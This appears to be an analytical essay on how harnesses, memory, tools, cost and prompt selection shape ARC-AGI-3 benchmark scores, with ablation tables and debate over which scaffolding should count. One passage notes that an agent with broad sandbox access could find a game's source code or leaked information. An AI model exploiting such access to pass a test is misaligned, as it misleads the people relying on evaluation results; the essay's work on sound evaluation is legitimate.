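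*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* concludes that RHAE strongly favours extensive planning over trial and error. In an action count, a harmless test of a key also counts the same as a move that loses the game, so a system that explores recklessly can score as well as a careful one. DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, gives players a limited number of lives, which Zeng and colleagues use to count failed attempts separately.

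Reporting the cost shows how much computing a result required. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost for this reason. Dividing the cost that ARC Prize gives for each GPT-6 Astra run by the 55 semi-private games shows what the second number adds:

| Reasoning setting | Standard: score | Standard: cost per game | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
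| Maximum | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

Astra's higher scores didn't come from spending more. The maximum setting was the cheapest in both harnesses. A model that reasons more about each move can finish in fewer moves, and each move it avoids saves the cost of processing the context again. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper than the Standard runs at every setting.

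Small differences in the table mean little, because ARC Prize runs each configuration only once. That may also partly explain why the low setting did worse than no reasoning in the Standard harness.

Cost can also distinguish systems with the same score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho at 100% on the public games for $2,986, or about $119 per game. A system that cost ten times as much to get the same result would have the same RHAE score.

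Dollars are only a rough measure of computing. ARC Prize uses retail prices, so a provider could make its model look more efficient by charging less. Comparisons with people are even less certain, because they depend on whether a person's cost is measured by pay or by energy. Astra's cheapest run cost about 25 times as much per game as the testers' pay. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a tester's brain used on one game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity, and Astra's run cost about 470,000 times that amount per game.

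Limiting spending is stricter than only reporting it. When o3 was tested on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, only its lower score qualified for the public leaderboard because the higher one had cost too much. The current testing policy allows at most $10,000 per run, or about $182 per semi-private game, but all twelve Astra runs exceeded that limit.

The 2026 competition on Kaggle instead limits hardware and time, giving every entry one graphics processor and nine hours for the whole set of hidden games. This stops entrants from raising their scores with more hardware, but they can still spend the nine hours on planning rather than exploration.

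To measure how much a system substitutes computation for exploration, a tester has to run it with several computing budgets and count its actions at each. If the number of actions falls steeply as the budget grows, the system is replacing exploration with computation. If the number hardly changes, the system's efficiency comes from something else, which may be the model's own ability to learn or work that people did before the run. Neither the action count nor the computing cost includes that earlier work.

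## What instructions, memory and tools add

A harness can raise a score mainly by supplying knowledge of the task, preserving what the system has found out, or extending what the system can compute. Take model M in the block-pushing game again. If the harness includes the rule that M can push blocks but not pull them, M no longer has to discover it. If M finds the rule by trial and the harness keeps M's note of it, M has still made the discovery but doesn't have to repeat it. A route-finding program supplies no rules, but it can find a sequence of pushes that M would have missed.

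We can tell supplied knowledge from preserved knowledge by asking whether the information existed before the run began. Tools are harder to classify. A route-finder, for example, contains no game rules, but someone chose to include it, perhaps after noticing that the public games reward planning.

Almost all the evidence on these aids comes from the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, which harness builders could study in advance.

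### Keeping what the model has worked out

OpenAI tested the effect of memory in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's original harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and cut the history at 175,000 characters. Suppose the model works out on turn 12 that a red tile reverses the arrow keys, but its reply contains only the word "left". On turn 13, the history shows that it pressed left and the square moved right, but the model has to work out the reversal again. By turn 60, the harness may have deleted the frames that showed the tile, in which case the model would need new experiments to recover the rule.

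With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It produced about a sixth as many output tokens, so more thinking can't explain the gain. According to OpenAI, Sol spent less time on each action and followed more coherent strategies. Compaction let it keep lessons from early in a long run. Without compaction, the context window would also have been nearly full most of the time, which can slightly impair a model.

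The 38.3% combines both changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI ran this test on its own model, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect on the semi-private games, where GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

The Astra runs also suggest that retained reasoning isn't the whole explanation. Astra's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning turned off, when there should be little private reasoning to retain. Most of that gain must have come from something else in the Provider Adapter harness, such as compaction.

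These settings preserve the model's own work, including the compact notation that models sometimes invent, but supply no knowledge of the games. ARC Prize found Astra writing lines such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the player's position, what it carried and which way it faced.

A fuller record is useful only if the model can find things in it. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, tested this with a harness from Duke University that writes every action and every resulting frame to a log file. The log can reach 320,000 lines, far more than fits in a context window, so the model has to search it. They gave GPT-5.5 different sets of tools on the public games, with at most 500 actions per game:

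| What the model had | Score |
|---|---|
| The log, and a tool for reading files | 23.1% |
| The same, plus text search | 27.2% |
| The same, plus Python | 38.3% |
| The same, plus tools for writing and editing files | 41.2% |
| All the tools, but no log | 24.0% |

The model scored no higher with a complete log it could only read than with a full set of tools and no log. Having both added about 17 points. The log and the ability to compute on it therefore seem to depend on each other, but measuring their separate effects would require a run with neither.

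Once the model had the log, other kinds of memory hardly mattered. When Fox and colleagues made the harness compact the conversation at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the score stayed about the same with the log (44.3%) but fell without it. Deleting the model's own files after every call lowered the score by half a point with the log and by four points without it.

The log helped most in games where the current frame doesn't reveal the rules. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In sb26 and cd82, where the frame shows most of what a player needs, GPT-5.5 did well with or without the log.

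The group also tried the log in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. The agent played five games in a row, carrying its log from each game to the next. The score estimates a human player's chance of winning after getting as far as the agent did. The log helped only modestly in the first game. GPT-5.6's best score across the five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. All five games used the same random seed, so the agent may have benefited from remembering that particular dungeon as well as from general lessons.

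### Strategies written in advance

*ARC-AGI-3* describes an early test of what human strategies can add. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

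ARC Prize drew two conclusions. The first was that the content of the frames and the interface don't keep models from playing these games, because models can solve some of them with "the right handcrafted strategy". One success is enough to show that a model can play in this format, but the format could still hurt performance in other games.

The second conclusion was that a specially engineered harness does not carry over from games its builders have seen to games they haven't. The TR87 result is evidence against this, since the harness transferred to that game even though it was not one of the three the researchers had worked with. The harness did not transfer to BP35. Two games picked from opposite extremes can show that transfer is uneven, but not how often it happens. Estimating that would require the scores on all 22 games the researchers had not seen.

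Claude Fable 5, a stronger model in a different harness, later scored 93.5% on BP35, so the zero there isn't evidence of a lasting limit either. ARC Prize compared the whole Duke harness with no harness, so we can't tell from the 97.1% how much its strategies helped and how much anything else it provided did.

It isn't always clear whether instructions count as knowledge of the task. Arcgentica, a harness from the company Symbolica, uses one agent to direct four others, called Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver, which share a database of hypotheses and findings. It scored 36.1% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Opus 4.6 within a day of the benchmark's release. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a forum thread about the result, lairv passed on the developers' view that the harness was not specific to ARC. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts.

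Whoever is right, Arcgentica's elaborate design may not have added much. Fox and colleagues rescored its runs under the current rules and got 39.0%. PRO-LONG scored 42.4% with the same model, a prompt of about 30 lines and no helper agents. The difference is too small on 25 games to show that PRO-LONG is better, but its searchable log evidently helped about as much as Arcgentica's prompts and team of agents.

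Some instructions clearly supply knowledge of the task. Bedi (2026) reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. GPT-5.6 may well have worked out the rules for itself, but Flash was given them. Flash's score therefore measures how well a model can follow a manual, which is useful to know but different from how well it can learn an unfamiliar game.

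### Writing a game's rules as a program

Schema, the harness of Zeng and colleagues, has the model express what it has learned as a program instead of notes. It works in four steps, which the model can repeat in any order:

1. **Hypothesise.** The model writes a program that takes the current frame and an action and predicts the next frame. The program identifies the objects on the screen and contains a rule for what each action does to them.
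2. **Certify.** The harness replays every recorded move through the program and lists the wrong predictions. In one level of ls20, a program predicted 138 of 139 moves correctly. It had the player's key staying orange when in fact the key turned blue. The model revised the program to include the colour change, and it then predicted all 139 moves.
3. **Plan.** The model names a target, such as finishing the level, and the harness searches for a route inside the program. This uses no actions in the real game. For the same level, the search examined 795 distinct states and found a route of 15 moves.
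4. **Act with verification.** The harness plays the planned moves one at a time and compares each result with the program's prediction. At the first mismatch it drops the rest of the plan and returns the unexpected result to the model.

The first two steps mainly preserve what the model has discovered in a form it can check. Planning extends what it can compute. None of the steps contains any game's rules, but the design assumes that a program can predict the next frame exactly. This suits ARC-AGI-3, whose games are deterministic, but would be less useful in games with random events.

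To find out which parts matter, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time. They ran each version with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions:

| Version of Schema | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% | |
| Without certification | 62.3% | 10.6 |
| Without planning | 59.2% | 13.7 |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% | 14.1 |
| Without verification during play | 52.4% | 20.5 |

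A run on another level of ls20 shows how the losses came about. The version without verification planned 43 moves on the assumption that it could reuse refuelling stations. The first move showed that this was wrong, because the used station disappeared, but the harness played the remaining 42 moves anyway and the player ran out of energy. Over the ten games, this version took 58% of its actions after a prediction in the same plan had already proved wrong.

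Removing certification caused a different kind of error. In the game AR25, the model changed its program to explain something on level 3, and the change broke the rules it had found on level 1. The program had predicted all 16 recorded moves from level 1, but after the change it predicted only one.

The losses in the table are less certain than they look. The same model with the complete harness averages 84.8% on these ten games in the paper's main results, but 72.9% in the ablation. The ablation's limit of 2,000 actions per game can't explain the difference, because in the main run the model had earned all its points within 956 actions. Unless another setting changed, the same system can vary by about 12 points from one run to the next. That is more than the loss from removing certification and nearly as much as two of the other losses, so only the effect of verification is clearly larger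 than the variation between runs.

Schema's overall effect is much larger than this variation. Across all 25 public games, Fable 5 scored 99.2% in Schema and 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding harness. Opus 4.8 scored 86.1% in Schema and 45.4% in Claude Code.

An earlier version of the result, also about 99%, depended partly on reruns, because the team replayed games that scored below 80 and kept the better score. Keeping the best run also raised scores in Fox and colleagues' tests. With Fable 5 and up to 2,000 actions per game, PRO-LONG averaged 94.6% in single runs and 97.4% for the better of two. With GPT-5.5 and 500 actions, it scored 41.2% in single runs and 60.1% for the best of five. Reruns can therefore raise a middling score much more than one already near the maximum.

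For GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort, public-set scores are available for four harnesses that offer progressively more:

| Harness | What the model could use | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's original | Recent moves and its own notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex | The same, plus files, code and shell commands | 62.3% |
| Schema | Tools for testing and searching its own program of the game | 96.7% |

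OpenAI reported the first two scores and Zeng and colleagues the last two, so the prompts and action limits may differ. The increases from one score to the next are still large enough to suggest that memory, general-purpose computing and a method for using them can each improve performance substantially. Sol's training data ends in February 2026, before the games came out, so the model is unlikely to have learned them in training, but the people who built the harnesses could study the games.

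Schema also helps in the text games of DiG-bench. Over three runs at medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won an average of 19.3 of the 21 public games in Schema and 8.7 in a basic harness. At maximum effort, the averages were 20.3 and 18.0. More reasoning appears to replace some of what Schema provides, although scores so close to 21 leave little room for a difference.

### Letting the model extend its own harness

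In Schema, people decided that the model should write a simulator. Other harnesses leave more of that decision to the model. PRO-LONG's prompt contains no instruction to write a simulator, but GPT-5.5 wrote one for the game m0r0 and used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. Strands Agents, which develops software for building agents, adopted PRO-LONG's log and reports a score of 99.95% on the public games. Its agent wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games, about 29 per game.

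*Continual Harness* (Feng, Karten and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the model revise its own instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro starts with minimal information about the games. During play, it can edit its system prompt, its stored memories, a set of helper agents and a library of "skills", which are Python routines it can rerun. After each completed level or game over, and at regular intervals, a separate model call rereads the record of the run and corrects all four. Each memory has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed), which should stop the model from treating guesses as facts.

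Continual Harness scored 20.54% on the public games and cost $774. Hermes, another harness that can save skills, scored 8.25% with the same model and cost $5,674. Saved skills produced 62% of the actions in Continual Harness. Hermes wrote plenty of code, but only 0.07% of its tool calls saved a skill or memory, so it often rewrote the same kind of program.

Hermes finished more levels than Continual Harness, 70 against 64. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference in score to efficiency. On the levels they finished, Continual Harness used 1.48 times as many actions as humans, and Hermes used 15.3 times as many. The stopping rules explain part of that contrast. Continual Harness ended a game when a level took more than five times the human number of actions, so none of its finished levels could have a ratio above five, while Hermes had no such limit. The gap in scores is more reliable,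 because a level that takes more than five times the human number earns less than 4%.

NVIDIA's AVO began as an agent for making software run faster on graphics processors. It keeps a persistent memory of earlier attempts and results, and a supervisor redirects the main agent when it stops making progress. With Claude Opus 5, it finished all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100.00%. But NVIDIA took several ideas for the game interface from VISTA, a harness designed for ARC-AGI-3, so the interface included some of what people had learned about these games.

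NVIDIA contrasts AVO's 100% with a score of about 30% for Opus 5 in ARC Prize's testing. Zeng and colleagues list that 30% as a semi-private result, while AVO played the public games. The two runs also used different reasoning settings, and NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference in scores to AVO. VISTA finished the same 183 levels with Opus 5, so AVO's particular design wasn't necessary. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, two months after the public games came out, so it may have included material about them.

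We can't rank PRO-LONG, Continual Harness and AVO by their scores, because their best results come from three different models. In all three, the system produces much of the useful content during the run. For example, a skill that Gemini wrote after level 2 of a game is something the system learned in that game. But people supplied the routine for saving, checking and reusing such skills, and the comparison with Hermes suggests that a model may not do these things even when it has the means.

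### Was the input format the obstacle?

Most of these harnesses give the model each frame as a grid of 4,096 characters or numbers, while human players see a picture. If models fail mainly because they can't read the grid, low scores are poor evidence of how they learn. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that perception, not planning, is the main obstacle.

Its most striking evidence is a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of ls20. The model used 200 to 300 actions without finishing when given the raw grid of numbers. With an image, it needed 12 to 24 actions. Adding a description of the parts of the image brought this to 12, and letting the model run Python reduced it to 6. People needed about 10. But each format had only one trial on one easy level, so chance could explain much of the difference.

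In a second test, on a harder level of the same game, Gemini failed with screenshots alone but succeeded in six actions when it also received an explanation of the objects and mechanics. The explanation contained the rules that a player is supposed to discover, so this isn't a test of perception.

The same problem affects Sarbloh, the harness that the paper builds on these findings. Sarbloh converts each frame into a briefing that begins with facts ordinary code can compute, such as which objects the player can reach and which shapes match when rotated. The briefing also contains guesses about which object is the player, which is the goal and which bar shows the remaining moves, along with an action to test each one. These guesses rely on game-design conventions that a person wrote into the software.

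On the opening frames of two games, this briefing earned 25 of 28 points for conveying what a player needs to know, and an older text format earned 3. The grading wasn't blind, and the briefing was developed on those same two games. On the other 23 public games, the reconstruction of the grid was always exact, but the guesses about the player were right in only 6 of 14 games, and the predictions of what actions do were fully correct in only 1 of 16. Computed facts about a frame therefore carry over to new games far better than built-in assumptions about what its objects are for.

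Other results show that strong models can do without pictures. AVO scored 100% using only text grids, and OpenAI tripled Sol's score while still sending frames as text. Providing pictures also doesn't guarantee a high score. Continual Harness gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model from the ls20 test, both a text grid and an image, and the model scored only 20.54%.

A model that can run code can write its own program to find the objects in a grid, as PRO-LONG's agents did. This may be why the text format seems to matter much less in harnesses with tools. The text format could still seriously handicap a weaker model or one without tools.

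Two Sarbloh runs on the public games come closest to testing the briefing directly. The run with the briefing scored higher (63.5% versus 59.4%) but finished fewer levels (138 versus 143). The paper calls the comparison only suggestive, because there was one run of each kind and the two also differed in other ways.

Sarbloh also played hidden games in the Kaggle competition, where it scored 16.53% with the briefing, up from a previous best of 10.98%. But the new version also changed how the harness stored memories and shortened the context. The previous improvement, from 6.06% to 10.98%, came with a persistent memory for goals, plans, hypotheses and findings. The hidden-game results therefore support better memory at least as strongly as better perception.

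The paper also compares the 16.53% with the 1.21% scored by the winner of the competition's first milestone prize, who used a different model. When the winner's harness ran the same model as Sarbloh on the public games, it finished 129 levels, while Sarbloh finished 143 with its briefing turned off. Much of the nearly fourteenfold difference on the hidden games may therefore have come from the model.

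With the briefing, Sarbloh scored 63.5% on public games but only 16.53% on hidden ones. The hidden games may be harder or less like the ones its developer had studied, and the nine-hour limit may leave less time for each. Schema, AVO and PRO-LONG haven't been run on hidden games, so we can't tell whether their scores would fall as much.

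## Deciding which scaffolding is legitimate

Harnesses such as Schema clearly raise scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize, OpenAI and the people who build harnesses disagree about which of the higher scores should count and what they are evidence of.

### From one official score to two

ARC Prize excluded harnesses from its official scores when it launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation wanted to measure AI systems' general intelligence, without the human intelligence that goes into designing a system for these games. Every model received the same short prompt and no tools. The foundation treated even the choice of tools as human help, because a designer who knows the games can pick tools that suit them. It compared a model under these conditions to a person walking into its testing centre for the first time.

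According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet holds that general intelligence means solving any new task independently. He argues that since ordinary people can solve the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions or tools, an AGI shouldn't need handcrafted prompts. In his view, either AGI is possible and will eventually solve the games as people do, or AI is an automation tool that will always need people to prepare it for each new task.

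This is a strong argument against hints, but a weaker one against memory and general tools. A system could permanently include software for storing notes and running code, which nobody would have to prepare for each task. Chollet's two positions leave such a system out.

Critics raised this problem early. In the forum thread that lairv opened about Symbolica's harness, krackers called the restriction arbitrary, because any use of tools requires a harness and ARC Prize had never defined which harnesses were valid. momom2 compared the exclusion to disallowing chain of thought (having a model write out its reasoning before it answers) on ARC-AGI-1. The comparison works for general methods like chain of thought, but not for a prompt full of advice about ARC-AGI-3, which would be useless elsewhere.

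OpenAI's objection in July was different because it concerned settings already in its products. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products retain that reasoning. It said it had also traced a low score on another public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped the reasoning. The best point in OpenAI's favour is that even a minimal harness involves choices. Someone decided to discard the reasoning, and that decision lowers a model's score more if its developer trained it to rely on that reasoning.

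ARC Prize replied that standard conditions make comparisons between providers fair. But The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize may have used an older type of interface for OpenAI's models, which lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the two providers' models were not tested under equal conditions.

Chollet then set a new rule. It excludes harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to all users of the interface. The Decoder interpreted this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

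ARC Prize's principle changed less than its practice. It had said from the start that it wanted to test systems served through a general-purpose interface, and it accepted that providers might run their own tools behind that interface. Retained reasoning is a feature of that kind of interface. Chollet's statement undermined ARC Prize's assumption that its own software was a neutral way to use such an interface.

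When ARC Prize published its results for GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it would report results from both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses from then on. The Provider Adapter harness raised Astra's score and made its runs about 3.7 times as fast overall. It also used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both harnesses.

Reporting both scores settles the argument about memory fairly well, since readers can use whichever score suits their question, but it leaves the argument about tools open. ARC Prize leaves code execution off by default, even behind the provider's interface, and promises to declare any exception. It also keeps web search off because searches could leak the semi-private games.

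### The case for scoring the whole system

NVIDIA describes a language model as only one component of an agent, because the harness determines how the model receives context, uses tools and recovers from failure. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the Strands Agents harness, compared with 30.16% officially, and the project's team concludes that a lot of intelligence goes unused without a harness.

The strongest case for allowing ordinary tools is that a model can't play at all without some software around it, so every score already reflects both the model and its software. If a model can solve unfamiliar games with just the ordinary tools for running commands, searching text and editing files, then it could already use those tools well, and a test without them missed that ability.

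ARC Prize partly agrees. *ARC-AGI-3* calls harness research economically valuable, and the foundation funds it. The first milestone prize in its 2026 competition offered $37,500 for the top open-source entries. Tufa Labs took first place with The Duck, in which a small open model plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize describes this as similar to the Duke harness, a design it had kept out of its official scores. Rewarding one harness and excluding the other is consistent, because the competition is for building the best system and the leaderboard is meant to track general-purpose models.

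A score for a whole system can be accurate and still provide no evidence about learning. ARC Prize submitted an entry to the community leaderboard to demonstrate this. Its Human Intelligence Harness, which the foundation describes as "maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness", scores 95.3%.

Harness builders also tend to compare their results with scores from a different set of games. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that its harness passed 113 of 182 levels with Opus 4.6, and compares this with about 0.25% for the same model without the harness. That figure equals the model's official score at launch, which ARC Prize measured on the semi-private games, while Symbolica used the public ones. Strands Agents appears to make the same mistake. Both harnesses surely helped a great deal, but the size of the gain is less certain than these comparisons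 suggest.

The most careful defence of Symbolica's approach came from the user cxdorn, who had worked on early versions of its software. In the same forum thread, cxdorn argued that advice on how to use a tool is a normal part of any harness, and that Symbolica was testing how well an agent plays when given a simple, efficient interface but no solutions. That is reasonable to study, but the result depends on the quality of the interface as well as on the model, so it can't be used as a score for the model alone.

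### Five questions about any aid

These arguments rest on a few facts about each aid, which a tester can establish separately:

- Who supplied the information in it, and when?
- Had they seen the test tasks, or tasks like them?
- Does the aid help on unrelated tasks?
- Can every user have it?
- Did the human test-takers have an equivalent?

The timing of scaffolding matters most when the claim is about learning, because model M can't discover a rule that was in its prompt before the first move.

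It can be hard to judge what a harness's builders had seen, because they can remove every trace of particular games and still design for the benchmark. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) presents a harness with no game-specific code, prompts or rules of thumb, and uses the same agent in every game. With GPT-5.5 it fully solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. The harness still contains a scripted controller, a predefined interface for models of a game's rules, and programs for checking those models and carrying out plans. The builders chose these parts because they suit games like these, so they supplied an approach even though they supplied no answers.

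An aid can also give a model information that nobody meant to supply. The agent in that study had broad access to the computer it ran on, and the paper describes how earlier versions of the harness leaked information and how the current version prevents those leaks. An agent that can run commands might find a game's source code on the same machine, so anyone who provides a sandbox has to check what it contains.

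Researchers can test an aid on unrelated tasks without knowing what its builder intended. *ARC-AGI-3* objects to harnesses that raise scores on its games "without improving performance on any other domain", and an experiment can test for that. PRO-LONG's log helped somewhat in NetHack, and Schema helped in the text games of DiG-bench, so both pass to some degree. But these are still games, and long coding or office tasks would be a harder check. An aid can also pass because a person supplied a widely useful idea, such as the advice to "write down every rule you discover", which helps almost everywhere. Retained reasoning contains no hint, but it would fail if the unrelated task were a single question and answer, where it does nothing.

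In July, Chollet set two conditions for an aid. It must be available to every user, and it must not have been developed for ARC-AGI-3. The first condition excludes very little on its own. Symbolica published its prompts and Strands Agents published its code, so anyone can use them, but publishing hints doesn't turn them into general knowledge. The second condition accounts for most of the exclusions. The first mainly prevents a provider from entering a special configuration that its customers can't buy.

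### What the human testers had

ARC Prize tries to use the same procedure for people and AI, so that no one benefits from extra information, context, strategy or answers. In its account of the human study, it writes that humans and AI "received identical information". Both got the same short prompt and a list of the available actions, and neither was told that this was an ARC test.

People and models can start with the same information and still play under different conditions. The biggest difference is memory. People remember their thoughts and plans from one move to the next, while M in the Standard harness keeps only what it wrote in its reply. Letting models retain their reasoning gives them something every human tester had, which is a good argument for allowing it.

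ARC Prize uses parity to argue against tools. Its testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so it treats Astra's results in PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools. This is a sound objection to the interpreter, but the objection to the scratch pad also applies to the Standard harness, because the notes that M carries forward are a scratch pad too. If parity meant having the same equipment, ARC Prize would have to take the notes away and leave M with no memory at all.

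A better standard is whether people could do the aid's job in some other way. Notes and retained reasoning stand in for a person's memory. Compaction roughly does too, since people also forget the details of early moves and remember the gist. A searchable log of every frame goes beyond human memory, because no tester could recall the exact position of every object 200 moves earlier. An interpreter that examines 100,000 positions exceeds human abilities by even more.

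Psychologists have met the same problem in language tests. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a study in which people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs across several nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. This unequal preparation largely explained the gap. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

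ARC-AGI-3's prompt avoids that mistake, but its schedule for human participants may repeat it. A participant attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session. By the last game, a typical person had played eight others and could have learned that the first level is easy, or that a shrinking bar means moves are running out. In the Standard harness, by contrast, M's notes last only for the current game. ARC Prize could measure how much this practice helped people by comparing their results on first and later games, or it could calculate the baseline from first games only.

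Giving models the same practice as people doesn't reliably make a comparison fair either. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) tried this with the n-back task, a memory test in which the subject sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. People usually practise on short sequences with an experimenter first. The researchers gave three models similar practice with feedback, and moved on to the test after two correct answers in a row:

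- Qwen 1.5 14B never managed two correct answers in a row in ten tries.
- Gemma 2 27B improved on the 2-back test and got worse on the 3-back test.
- Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 99% on 2-back but dropped sharply on 3-back.

These models are small by current standards, but the result is still a reason to measure how a practice round affects a model before treating it as equivalent to a person's.

Millière and Rathkopf offer a way to decide which differences to remove. They call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. For example, a student who fails a problem in mental arithmetic may solve it at once with pen and paper. If the test is meant to measure mathematical ability, not memory, the student should get pen and paper.

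It is hard to agree on what the test is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles that closely resembles the one over ARC-AGI-3. Models did well on analogies in the ordinary alphabet and worse when researchers scrambled its order. One side took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The other replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, a separate skill from analogy and one that language models performed badly without a Python interpreter.

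In ARC-AGI-3, reading a block's coordinates from 4,096 numbers looks auxiliary, because the designers wanted to test reasoning, not perception. Code that extracts the coordinates therefore seems fair. Code that searches for the best route is harder to justify, because *ARC-AGI-3* names planning as one of the four abilities it tests. If M writes the search program itself, it deserves credit for knowing how to plan with a program. But it still used a tool that the human testers lacked, so a fair comparison would need people who also had that tool.

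### Prompt selection as hidden help

A tester can help a model without writing any hints, by trying many prompts and keeping the best one. The final prompt may appear to contain no help, but the tester used the results from all the prompts to choose it.

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) showed how much the extra examples used to choose a prompt could matter. Researchers at the time claimed that models learned tasks from a handful of examples, but they often chose the prompt's wording by its accuracy on many other examples, which they didn't count. Perez and colleagues called this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the tester has only the handful of examples, both for teaching the model and for choosing the prompt.

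They tested nine models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families on completing facts, such as the birthplace of Dante. For each of 41 kinds of fact they had about 12 alternative wordings and five examples. One way of choosing among the wordings, cross-validation, works like this:

1. Put four of the five examples into the prompt and measure the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for the fifth.
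2. Repeat this until each example has been the one left out.
3. Choose the wording with the best total.

The other method was similar, except that the model predicted each example from the ones before it. Wordings chosen by either method scored five to seven points below the best wording and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. If an average wording scored 40% and the best 48%, using the five examples to choose a wording would raise the score to about 42% or 43%. The rest of the gain required additional examples, which the model supposedly did not need.

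Cross-validation found the best wording for the largest GPT-3 model 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Across the models, selection had about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by around 13% compared with an average wording. A smaller model whose prompt was chosen with the extra examples often beat a larger one whose prompt was chosen without them, so this hidden help could reverse a ranking. Perez and colleagues concluded that a tuned system should be compared with systems that train on all the examples its developers used.

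Current models may depend less on exact wording than GPT-3 did, but designers now also choose tools, memory formats and whole teams of agents, and each choice is another chance to tune. Some of the apparent gain will also be luck. Suppose a builder tries 20 equally good harnesses on the public games, and chance typically moves each result about five points up or down. The best result will overstate its harness's ability by about nine points. A fresh run on the same games removes that luck, but only testing on different games shows how much of the remaining gain comes from fitting the harness to the public ones.

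Recent work automates the choice. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) lets agents change their own harnesses while they play the public ARC-AGI-3 games. It compares three versions of the VISTA harness:

- One stays fixed throughout the run.
- One can improve its memory.
- One can also change its skills, its tools and its hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set points.

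The version with a fixed harness matters because an agent that revises its harness also gets more time and more attempts, which could raise its score even if its revisions were useless. The study found that the changes themselves clearly helped. Each model started every game with the same prompt and tools, so it made its choices from experience within the run. This is much better than having a builder try 20 harnesses beforehand, although people still chose the starting version and what the agent could change.

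Even ARC Prize's short prompt involved choices. ARC Prize told the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn, but didn't warn it that private reasoning would disappear. A model that responded by writing longer notes would do better than an equally able one that didn't. A tester can limit this problem by settling on the prompt before seeing any scores, or by giving every provider the same number of tries on public games and then testing on hidden ones.

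### Scaffolding that the model writes itself

When a model writes its own aids, we have to know what experience went into them before we can decide how to assign credit. Knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them isn't enough.

GPT-6 Astra is a clear case of a model writing its own programs during the test. In PRO-LONG, it played tu93, a maze game with guards. ARC Prize reports that it started with a navigation program, added combat rules in a second program and moving patrols in a third, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what it observed. Everything specific to the maze came from Astra's own play, so Astra deserves credit for the programs. Credit for the score goes to the whole system, because people supplied the sandbox and the log.

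Bedi's experiment shows how the credit an agent deserves changes with the source of its experience. In cold runs, the agent starts with no knowledge of the game. In warm runs, it reads the manual it wrote on an earlier run, and in seeded runs, it reads another model's manual.

| Model | Run | Score on the public games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cold | 96.15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Warm (best) | 100.00% |
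| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Cold | 37.33% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Seeded by GPT-5.6 | 96.42% |
| GLM-5.2 | Cold | 7.92% |
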